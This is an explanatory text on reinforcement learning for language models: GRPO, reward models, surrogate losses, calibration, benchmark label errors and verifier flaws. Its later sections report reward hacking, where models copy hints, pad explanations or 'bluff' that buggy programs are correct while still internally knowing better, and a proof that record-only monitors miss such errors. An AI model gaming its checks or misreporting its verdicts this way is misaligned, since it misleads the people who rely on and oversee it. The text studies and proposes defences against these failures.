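Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have often used for language models, calculates advantages with a learned value function. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this usually means training a second model about as large as the first. The values are also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. The paper introduces group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value model and uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as the baseline.

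Suppose the model answers a question 8 times and 2 answers are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage (its reward minus the mean) of +0.75, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely.

The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

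| Right answers out of 8 | Advantages (right, wrong) | After division (right, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, 0 | none, 0 |
| 1 | 0.875, −0.125 | 2.65, −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1 |
| 7 | 0.125, −0.875 | 0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 | 0, none | 0, none |

Division gives more weight to groups whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Some researchers leave it out, including Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), who train models with groups of 8 in *Honesty Is a Race*.

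If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward. This happens in fewer than 1% of groups when the model gets the question right half the time, but in 92% of groups when its success rate is 1% or 99%. Very hard questions therefore produce little signal, and so do the occasional mistakes of a model that is nearly always right.

GRPO also limits how far the model can change. For each token, let ρ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The method maximises the average over tokens of

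$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ within ε of 1. Once a token in a good answer has become more likely by a fraction ε, raising its probability further brings no gain until the model samples new answers. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy, and this penalty can still change the model when all the advantages are zero.

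In the original experiment, *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model, using about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampling 64 answers to each. Scores improved on all the benchmarks, including ones with no related questions in the reinforcement learning data.

### Where the rewards come from

In games and simulations, the environment gives rewards according to rules a designer wrote. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a grid with a cliff, where each move subtracts 1 point and stepping off the cliff subtracts 100. An agent gets the highest total by taking a short path to the goal without falling.

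There is no rule for scoring how helpful an explanation is or how well a letter is written, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a model of people's preferences instead. Lambert (2025) sets out three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model using the reward model's scores.

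The usual way to fit the reward model is the Bradley-Terry method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each a score. The predicted probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice they actually made:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{chosen} - r_{rejected})}}$$

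This is the spam filter's log loss applied to the difference between two scores. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If people had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. Gradient descent raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's.

The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, and no particular score means "correct". GRPO suits such a reward model because it also only compares answers to the same question. But when two false answers are compared, one still wins, and training on the resulting scores can reinforce it.

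A verifiable reward is one that a program can assign by grading the model's output. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the common form, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This still requires someone to know the final answer, but not to write out the reasoning that leads to it.

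For some tasks, a verifier can confirm one answer but not its opposite. Bottman and Oblomkov ask a model whether a program has a bug. If the model outputs yes and supplies an input on which the program fails, running the program confirms the bug. Tests cannot confirm a no answer, because they may miss the case that triggers the bug. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it just as it would a right one.

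The sources of reward can also overlap. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model for its GRPO experiment, but trained that model on labels from a rule that checked whether answers were correct.

### Finding the step that mattered

A final reward doesn't show which part of a long attempt caused success or failure, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Williams found the version of REINFORCE with a single reward at the end especially slow, and explained that it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before. GRPO with a final reward does the same. If a model writes 900 correct tokens of a proof and then makes an error that invalidates it, all 900 get the same negative advantage as the error.

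Sound steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many attempts training tends to favour them. In longer tasks, more steps share each reward, so it takes more attempts to separate the useful steps from the rest. The problem is worse for agents, which may search, write files and run programs many times before anyone can judge the result.

Process supervision rewards each reasoning step. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a reward model scores the steps, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1, +0.5 and −1, their tokens get advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −1. The second step gets a negative advantage despite its good score because the third step scored −1.

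Developers can also estimate a step's effect by restarting an attempt from just before and just after it. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from before the step but only 1 of 8 succeeds from after it, the estimated chance of success has dropped from 0.75 to 0.125, and the step probably caused the drop. This change is a temporal-difference error measured with real outcomes, but assessing one step this way takes 16 extra runs.

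A more recent response is on-policy distillation, which the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book includes among the core methods of post-training. The model being trained (the student) writes its own answer. A teacher model, usually a stronger one, then calculates the probabilities it would have given the next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student still learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, but gets a signal at every token instead of one score at the end. Because the student again has a target to copy, it can pick up the teacher's errors along with its skill.

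## Why the loss is a proxy for being right

People who train a classifier usually want it to make as few mistakes as possible. Training instead lowers the average loss, which is measured against targets that can be wrong. A model can therefore lower its loss while making more mistakes, or match every target and still be wrong about the world.

### Why training does not count mistakes

As with the toy spam filter's 0–1 loss, most small changes to a parameter don't change the number of mistakes. The slope of that number is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to adjust the parameter. Log loss can fall even while the answer stays wrong. For example, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.40 to 0.41 lowers the log loss from 0.92 to 0.89.

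One could instead search for the parameters that make the fewest mistakes, without using slopes. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that this takes an impractical amount of computation for many kinds of model. It is hard even for linear classifiers, which, like the toy spam filter, add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows.

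Most learning algorithms minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the one people care about. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for the number of mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected reward, which changes smoothly with the probabilities of the answers.

### When a lower loss means fewer mistakes

Two models answer the same ten yes/no questions:

| Model | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy | Average log loss |
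|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 every time | 100% | 0.67 |
| B | 0.99 nine times, 0.40 once | 90% | 0.10 |

Model B has a much lower average loss than model A, so training favors it. Model A is barely right each time and has a loss of 0.67 on every answer. Model B has a loss of 0.92 on its one mistake but only 0.01 on each of the others. If all that matters is whether each answer is right, A is the better model.

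A low loss does limit the number of mistakes. A wrong verdict means the model gave the right answer a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, or about 0.69. B's losses add up to 1.01, so a model with that total can have made at most one mistake. A model with A's total of 6.73 could have made up to nine.

Bartlett and colleagues proved a more general result about what happens as the loss approaches its lowest possible value. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's verdict be the sign of its score f(x). The surrogate φ is a function of the margin, y times f(x), which is positive when the verdict is right. Write R for the error rate and R* for the lowest error rate that any function of the inputs could achieve, and write R_φ and R*_φ for the same two quantities measured with the surrogate. Then for every function f and every source of data,

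$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi$$

where ψ depends only on the choice of surrogate. The right-hand side is the excess loss, and R(f) − R* is the excess error. For a suitable surrogate, ψ is zero only at zero, so bringing the excess loss down to zero brings the excess error down to zero too.

A surrogate is suitable in this sense if it is "classification-calibrated". This means that whenever one label is more likely than the other for a given input, scores that favour the less likely label cannot achieve the lowest expected loss. Bartlett and colleagues found that a convex surrogate, one whose graph never curves downwards, is classification-calibrated exactly when its slope at a margin of zero exists and is negative. The log loss, which is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) at margin m, meets this condition because its slope at zero is −½.

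For the log loss, the inequality implies that the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible, and 0.00005 guarantees one within 1 point. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that smooth surrogates in general follow a square-root relation near zero. Halving the bound on excess error therefore requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

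The example of A and B is consistent with this theorem. A model that assigned the right answer a probability of 0.99 all ten times would have a lower loss than either, 0.01, and make no mistakes. The theorem covers a choice among all measurable functions of the inputs, but training on real data chooses from a smaller set. If A and B were the only models available, training would pick the one that makes more mistakes.

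### When the model is too limited

Ben-David and colleagues give an example in which a linear classifier goes badly wrong. With numbers filled in, it has 100 cases and one input x:

| Cases | Input x | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.01 | yes |
| 45 | −0.01 | no |
| 5 | −1 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | no |

The classifier multiplies x by a weight and answers yes if the result is positive. With any positive weight, it gets 90 cases right. But log loss is lowest at a weight of about −3, where the classifier gets 90 cases wrong. The average loss there is 0.64, compared with about 0.91 at a weight of +3.

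This happens because the 90 cases near zero get scores near zero whichever sign the weight has, so each has a loss of about 0.69. The ten distant cases each have a loss of about 3 with the positive weight and almost none with the negative one. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex surrogate has this weakness. For any error rate above zero, however small, there are data on which the best linear classifier achieves that rate but minimising the surrogate gives an error rate close to 100%. A more flexible model could predict yes at 0.01 and −1 and no at the other two points, getting everything right with a loss near zero, as the theorem guarantees.

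A weaker guarantee holds for linear classifiers if most cases lie well away from the boundary. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier puts all but 1% of cases on the correct side of its boundary, at least 0.1 away from it. Minimising the hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − m), then gives an error rate below 11%. Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below half that figure.

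Zhong derives guarantees that take the model's limits into account, and finds settings where no useful guarantee exists. One is classification when an adversary can alter each input slightly and training uses a convex loss. Large neural networks can represent far more functions than a straight line can, so reversals as extreme as the one above are probably rare in practice. But of two imperfect models, the one with the lower loss doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes.

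### Honest probabilities

Preferring B makes more sense if people will use the probabilities as well as the verdicts. A doctor would treat a 51% chance of cancer differently from a 99% chance, and A never gives more than 51%.

Cross-entropy belongs to a family of measures called proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected log loss is

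$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper. The plain difference without the square is not. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, the expected losses are:

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Plain difference | Mistakes |
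|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The plain difference rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty, and the mistake count is the same for every forecast above 0.5. Forecasting tournaments use the strictly proper rules. Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Many tests of language models count only right answers, so a guess scores better on average than "I don't know".

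A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a classifier is 80% confident about each image in a set, it should be right on 80% of them. Model A is badly calibrated, since it is 51% confident and always right. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while keeping them calibrated.

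A proper loss favours calibration, but a limited model may be unable to produce the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a model is still close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. Suppose that a model is right on only 60% of the cases where it assigns its answer a probability of 70%. Its average log loss on them is 0.696, slightly worse than if it had assigned 50%. Changing the 70% to 60% lowers the loss to 0.673. Training has probably already made adjustments this simple in a well-trained network.

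Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are also calibrated on whole answers. They asked each question many times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning in post-training and step-by-step reasoning before answering each broke the calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) likewise warns that token probabilities may not be reliable estimates of correctness after post-training.

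Even a perfectly calibrated model only agrees with its targets, which can be wrong, as in the example of the misprinted square root. A language model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If most texts finish a sentence with a popular misconception, the model minimises its loss by giving that misconception the highest probability, so its most likely answer is false.

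### Errors in the answer key

Labels written specifically to be correct also contain errors, even in the test sets that researchers use to compare models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and five people then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three people agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

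ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 label errors among 50,000 images. For about half of these, most reviewers agreed on a different label. The rest included images that fitted two labels, that fitted none, or that the reviewers could not agree on. So some of what counts as label error comes from images that have no single right label.

Later audits found similar problems in tests for language models. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions written by experts. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version, cites a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers to 16 of 99 questions. The answer to another question, about metal fatigue, depended on the maximum number of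 stress cycles assumed. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

Tests of agents have the added difficulty that someone must specify what a completed task looks like. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests, were faulty. An agent's score on such a set depends heavily on how it happens to handle the faulty tasks.

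As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes can come from errors in the answer key. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They initially marked wrong several answers from the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The experts who had contributed the problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the agent had been right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score, although an agent is unlikely to match an incorrect numerical answer by chance.

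For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend each key, rechecked every objection. They rejected 125 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option. Most of the 612 were questions on which leading models disagreed or that all twelve tested models had missed, so the rate of faulty keys in the whole exam is much lower. Removing the 125 questions from the exam raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. At least eight models agreed on the same answer to 94 of the questions that all twelve had missed, and the audit rejected the key for 59 of those 94. No clinician has confirmed these judgements, and an AI auditor may share some of the models' mistakes.

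Bad answer keys can also hide real failures, because people who assume that the last few per cent of errors on a test are label noise stop looking at them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen benchmarks and found that the leading models of the time still failed some primary-school word problems.

An imperfect answer key also changes what a high score means. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and each question has one right answer, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have reproduced some of the key's errors.

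Test labels can end up in training too. Land and Bikel note in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) that developers build new benchmarks and reward-model training data from older benchmarks, and the errors carry over. They found mislabelled questions by looking for those that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to get "wrong". Of the 200 questions this method ranked as most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled. In reinforcement learning, a faulty answer key produces faulty rewards, which can lead to reward hacking.

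### What training does with wrong labels

Random labeling errors partly cancel out. Suppose people sorting mail mislabel each message with probability 0.2, whatever it contains. For a message that is really spam, the loss is lowest when the model assigns a spam probability of 0.8 instead of 1. The model becomes less confident, but its classification is still right. In a yes/no task, random errors reverse the best classification only if they affect more than half the labels.

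Label errors cancel out only over many examples. A model that learned from only one label would learn the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If it learned from the majority of three labels for similar messages, it would be wrong about 10% of the time, and with eleven labels about 1%. The model also has to treat similar messages alike. A model with enough parameters to memorise each message separately can lower its training loss by memorising the wrong labels too.

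Systematic errors don't cancel. If the people sorting the mail always mark newsletters as spam, more labels only make the model more certain that newsletters are spam. Northcutt and colleagues found that most errors in their test sets were systematic. People are more likely to mislabel a dog as a coyote than as a car.

A model can learn even a mistake that people make less than half the time. Suppose people label 30% of tigers as cheetahs, mostly in blurred photographs. A model that can't detect blur will call every tiger a tiger, because that is the more common label. A model that can detect blur will lower its loss by calling the blurred ones cheetahs, and so will learn to predict which mistakes people make.

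Northcutt and colleagues observed this pattern in image classifiers. On mislabelled test images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the errors in ImageNet did not change the overall ranking of models, because correctly labelled images far outnumbered mislabelled ones. But the researchers calculated that if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would be more accurate on the corrected labels than the larger ResNet-50, though ResNet-50 would still look better to anyone who had only the original labels.

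### Right for the wrong reason

A model can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. In the spam study by Androutsopoulos and colleagues, all the legitimate messages came from a linguistics mailing list. A filter could do well on them by treating linguistics vocabulary as a sign of legitimate mail, and then block an ordinary dinner invitation. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a clue like this, which predicts the target in the available data but has little to do with the task.

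*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) measures a shortcut in data where each example has two sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence, so it could not do the task as intended. It still classified about 67% of one widely used test set and 53% of another correctly, compared with about a third for guessing.

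The clues came from how people had made the data. Workers received a first sentence and wrote a second one to fit each label, and many wrote contradictions by adding words such as "nobody" or "never". The labels were mostly correct, but a negative word was often enough to predict them. More capable models that saw both sentences did much worse on the examples that the one-sentence classifier had got wrong, which suggests that they relied partly on the same clues.

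Gradient descent increases the weight on any feature that lowers the loss, even one that a person wouldn't accept as a reason for the answer. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal these shortcuts, because the same features predict the answer there too. Researchers can expose a shortcut by removing the information the task requires and checking whether a model can still do better than chance, as Gururangan and colleagues did, or by testing on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

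## When reward rises and correctness falls

A faulty answer key does more damage in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than on a test, because training makes the model more likely to repeat every wrong answer that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls these answers accepted errors. An example is a program that passes all the available tests but fails on other inputs.

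Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while true performance falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. This definition doesn't require any intent to cheat, since ordinary gradient steps towards a higher proxy reward can move a model to a policy with a lower true reward.

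Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this divergence between reward and quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimised against a learned reward model and tracked its score alongside that of a second, "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. The gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

A program that checks answers can also accept bad ones, though it looks safer than a learned reward model. Moya and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule. The verifier accepted this because it checked only whether the labels were correct. Software tests also miss errors. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers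 Get Hacked*, cite a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, accept an incorrect fix.

### How accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues track two numbers during training. Acceptance, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer. The wrong share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. They assume the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q).

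Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 0.60 to 0.80, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward rises by a third, but correct answers fall slightly, from 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42 of all answers to 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40. Accepted errors rise from 0.18 to 0.40.

Two effects compete here. With the wrong share fixed at 0.3, the extra acceptance would have added 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 to correctness. The higher wrong share took away 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16. For very small steps, correctness falls exactly when

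$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots mean rates of change.

It may seem odd that the wrong share can grow at all, since the verifier pays the same for both kinds of accepted answer. A model with only three possible answers shows how it happens. One answer is correct, one is an accepted error and the verifier rejects the third. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the average reward is 0.5 and both accepted answers have an advantage of 0.5. The slope of the expected reward with respect to an answer's score is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for the correct answer and 0.15 for the error. The error's score rises faster only because the model already gives that answer more often. Following the exact gradient from this starting point gives:

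| Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Acceptance | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

At first both accepted answers take probability from the rejected one, so the model improves. Once the model rarely gives the rejected answer, the error can keep growing only by displacing the correct answer. If training continued forever, the probability of the correct answer would approach zero. If the correct answer had started at 0.3 and the error at 0.2, the correct answer would have displaced the error instead.

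In a neural network, different answers share parameters, so the more common answer doesn't always win. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average gradients of the log-probability for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that the wrong share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with the wrong share, so accepted errors can increase faster as they become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For instance, a programming model that learns to handle the tested cases will write fewer rejected programs, but the easiest way to handle those cases may be to memorise the expected outputs.

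In simulated problems where a model makes one choice in each situation, correctness fell throughout training when half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong at the start, correctness rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. Correctness can therefore fall even if most accepted answers are correct at the start, and an early improvement may not last.

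### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer is not guaranteed to find accepted errors by studying the training record alone, even if it contains every question, answer, reward, probability and gradient.

The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. In the first, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some accepted answers are wrong. At the first step, the model gets the same question, gives the same answer and receives the same reward in both cases, so training makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from the same model, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Because the two training records are identical, a monitor that sees only the record must raise an alarm in both cases or in neither.

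A developer may know that some accepted answers are wrong, but the record doesn't show which ones. So no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct answers were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the record would be the same, but the correction would do the opposite of what the developer wanted. The same limit applies to the common precaution of penalising a model for changing too much.

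The proof shows that no monitor is guaranteed to work on every possible task, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular one. For example, a programmer can read an accepted program and notice that it only lists the expected outputs, because the programmer knows something about the task that the record doesn't contain.

### Checking a sample of the answers

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. Training then adds a correction that makes the audited errors less likely. Before applying the correction, the method removes the part that points along the reward gradient, so acceptance keeps rising at the same rate for the moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

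They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question came with a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the group method described earlier, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

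The mathematical guarantee depends on conditions that the experiment did not fully meet. It assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce, that their verdicts are accurate, and that the correction stays strong enough to overcome the pull of the reward. It also assumes a fixed verifier and infinitely small training steps. Partial audits can work if correcting the audited errors also reduces the others. In this experiment, almost every error came from copying the hint, so this requirement was easy to meet. A model that finds many unrelated ways to fool a verifier would need broader audits.

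Wang (2026) got good results from far fewer checks in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*. A model of the same size practised arithmetic with suggested answers that were right 30% of the time. The proxy reward was higher when the model copied the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion was right. Training raised the proxy reward to 0.959, while accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. By the end, the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time. Making the penalty for drifting from the starting model ten times larger kept accuracy at 0.798, but this was no better than at the start.

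Wang then checked a random 5% of the answers. Simply replacing the proxy score with the true score on those answers didn't help, and accuracy ended at 0.320. The method that worked gives each answer the reward

$$R = g + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(Y - g)$$

where g is the estimated score, Y is the true score, ρ is the fraction of answers checked, and V is 1 if this answer was among them and 0 if not. Suppose a wrong answer has an estimated score of 0.9. Nineteen times out of twenty it earns 0.9. The other time it earns 0.9 − 0.9/0.05 = −17.1, which brings the average to exactly zero, the true score. With simple replacement the average would be 0.855, so the wrong answer would still pay well.

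This method reached an accuracy of about 0.98, the same as when Wang checked every answer. Training took 1,288 checks instead of 25,600, plus 4,096 to set up the estimated scores. When trained only on the checked answers, weighted up in the same way, the model reached 0.975 without the set-up but learned more slowly. The occasional large corrections make training noisier, and the method works only if someone can establish the truth for a random sample of answers, which is easy in arithmetic but much harder for long-term medical advice.

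### When only one verdict can be proved

In the bug-finding task that Bottman and Oblomkov use, tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so rewarding the verdict "correct" also rewards that verdict on programs whose bugs the tests miss. They call a "correct" verdict on a buggy program a bluff and count a "buggy" verdict on such a program as honest.

Let b be the pay for saying "correct", which the verifier can't check. Let r be the pay for an input that makes the program fail, and let p be the model's success rate at finding one in a buggy program. The bluff earns b for certain, and trying to prove the bug earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

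$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One coding model succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts to prove a bug. If a proven bug and an unproved verdict of "correct" both earned a reward of 1, the model would average 0.735 for trying to prove a bug and 1 for calling the buggy program correct. Training would then teach it to call buggy programs correct, even though it can prove most of the bugs. For the two choices to earn the same on average, the reward for a proven bug has to be 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for the unproved verdict.

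They tested this rule in seven conditions, including two coding models, primary-school mathematics questions with an option to say "I don't know", and logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts. Most runs with a ratio far enough below 1 did collapse.

Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the model got better at proving its verdicts. On one set of puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell at first in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. All nine control runs below the threshold collapsed, while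 five of the nine matching runs with a real verifier survived.

Honesty can also fall at first when the ratio is above 1. The training set includes programs without bugs, and learning to call those "correct" makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct too. In the coding runs at a ratio of 1.25, honest verdicts fell nearly to zero before recovering, and they were still rising when training ended. Training one model only on buggy programs removed the dip, but within 30 steps that model called every correct program buggy.

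Rewarding proven bugs too heavily causes the same kind of mistake. At a ratio of 2, the two coding models recognised 79% and 78% of correct programs, about as many as before or slightly more. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, although they now flagged 93% and 87% of the buggy ones. A developer who measured only the share of buggy programs flagged would have preferred the higher ratio.

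Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high reward and lowering it once the model's success rate has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs trained this way stayed at least 67% honest. At the same reward level, runs that started from the original model fell to between 4% and 15% and recovered to at most 47%. The models were small, and the coding results come from only one run at each ratio, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems. But the basic comparison applies wherever training rewards one verdict without checking it.

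The collapsed models still had information about the right verdict but no longer reported it. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to detect whether a puzzle's conclusion followed. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still correctly ranked a random pair of puzzles, one whose conclusion followed and one whose conclusion didn't, 92% to 99% of the time.

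### How much a better verifier helps

Training with accurate verifiers has brought large, real gains. Arunkumar and colleagues credit this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, mostly in mathematics and programming, where checks are more exact. Reward hacking alone also would not easily explain the gains on unrelated benchmarks in the *DeepSeekMath* experiment.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared an exact verifier with flawed ones. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action. The system's rules covered 124,416 possible situations, and a program could calculate exactly which features had decided each case. Training on the exact reward raised the model's score for faithful explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on rules not used in training.

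They then trained the same starting model with seven kinds of flawed verifier. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three had decided the outcome. Its score from the flawed verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Another verifier checked only the final decision, which the model already got right. Nearly every answer received the full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Using a language model as a judge did no harm in this experiment.

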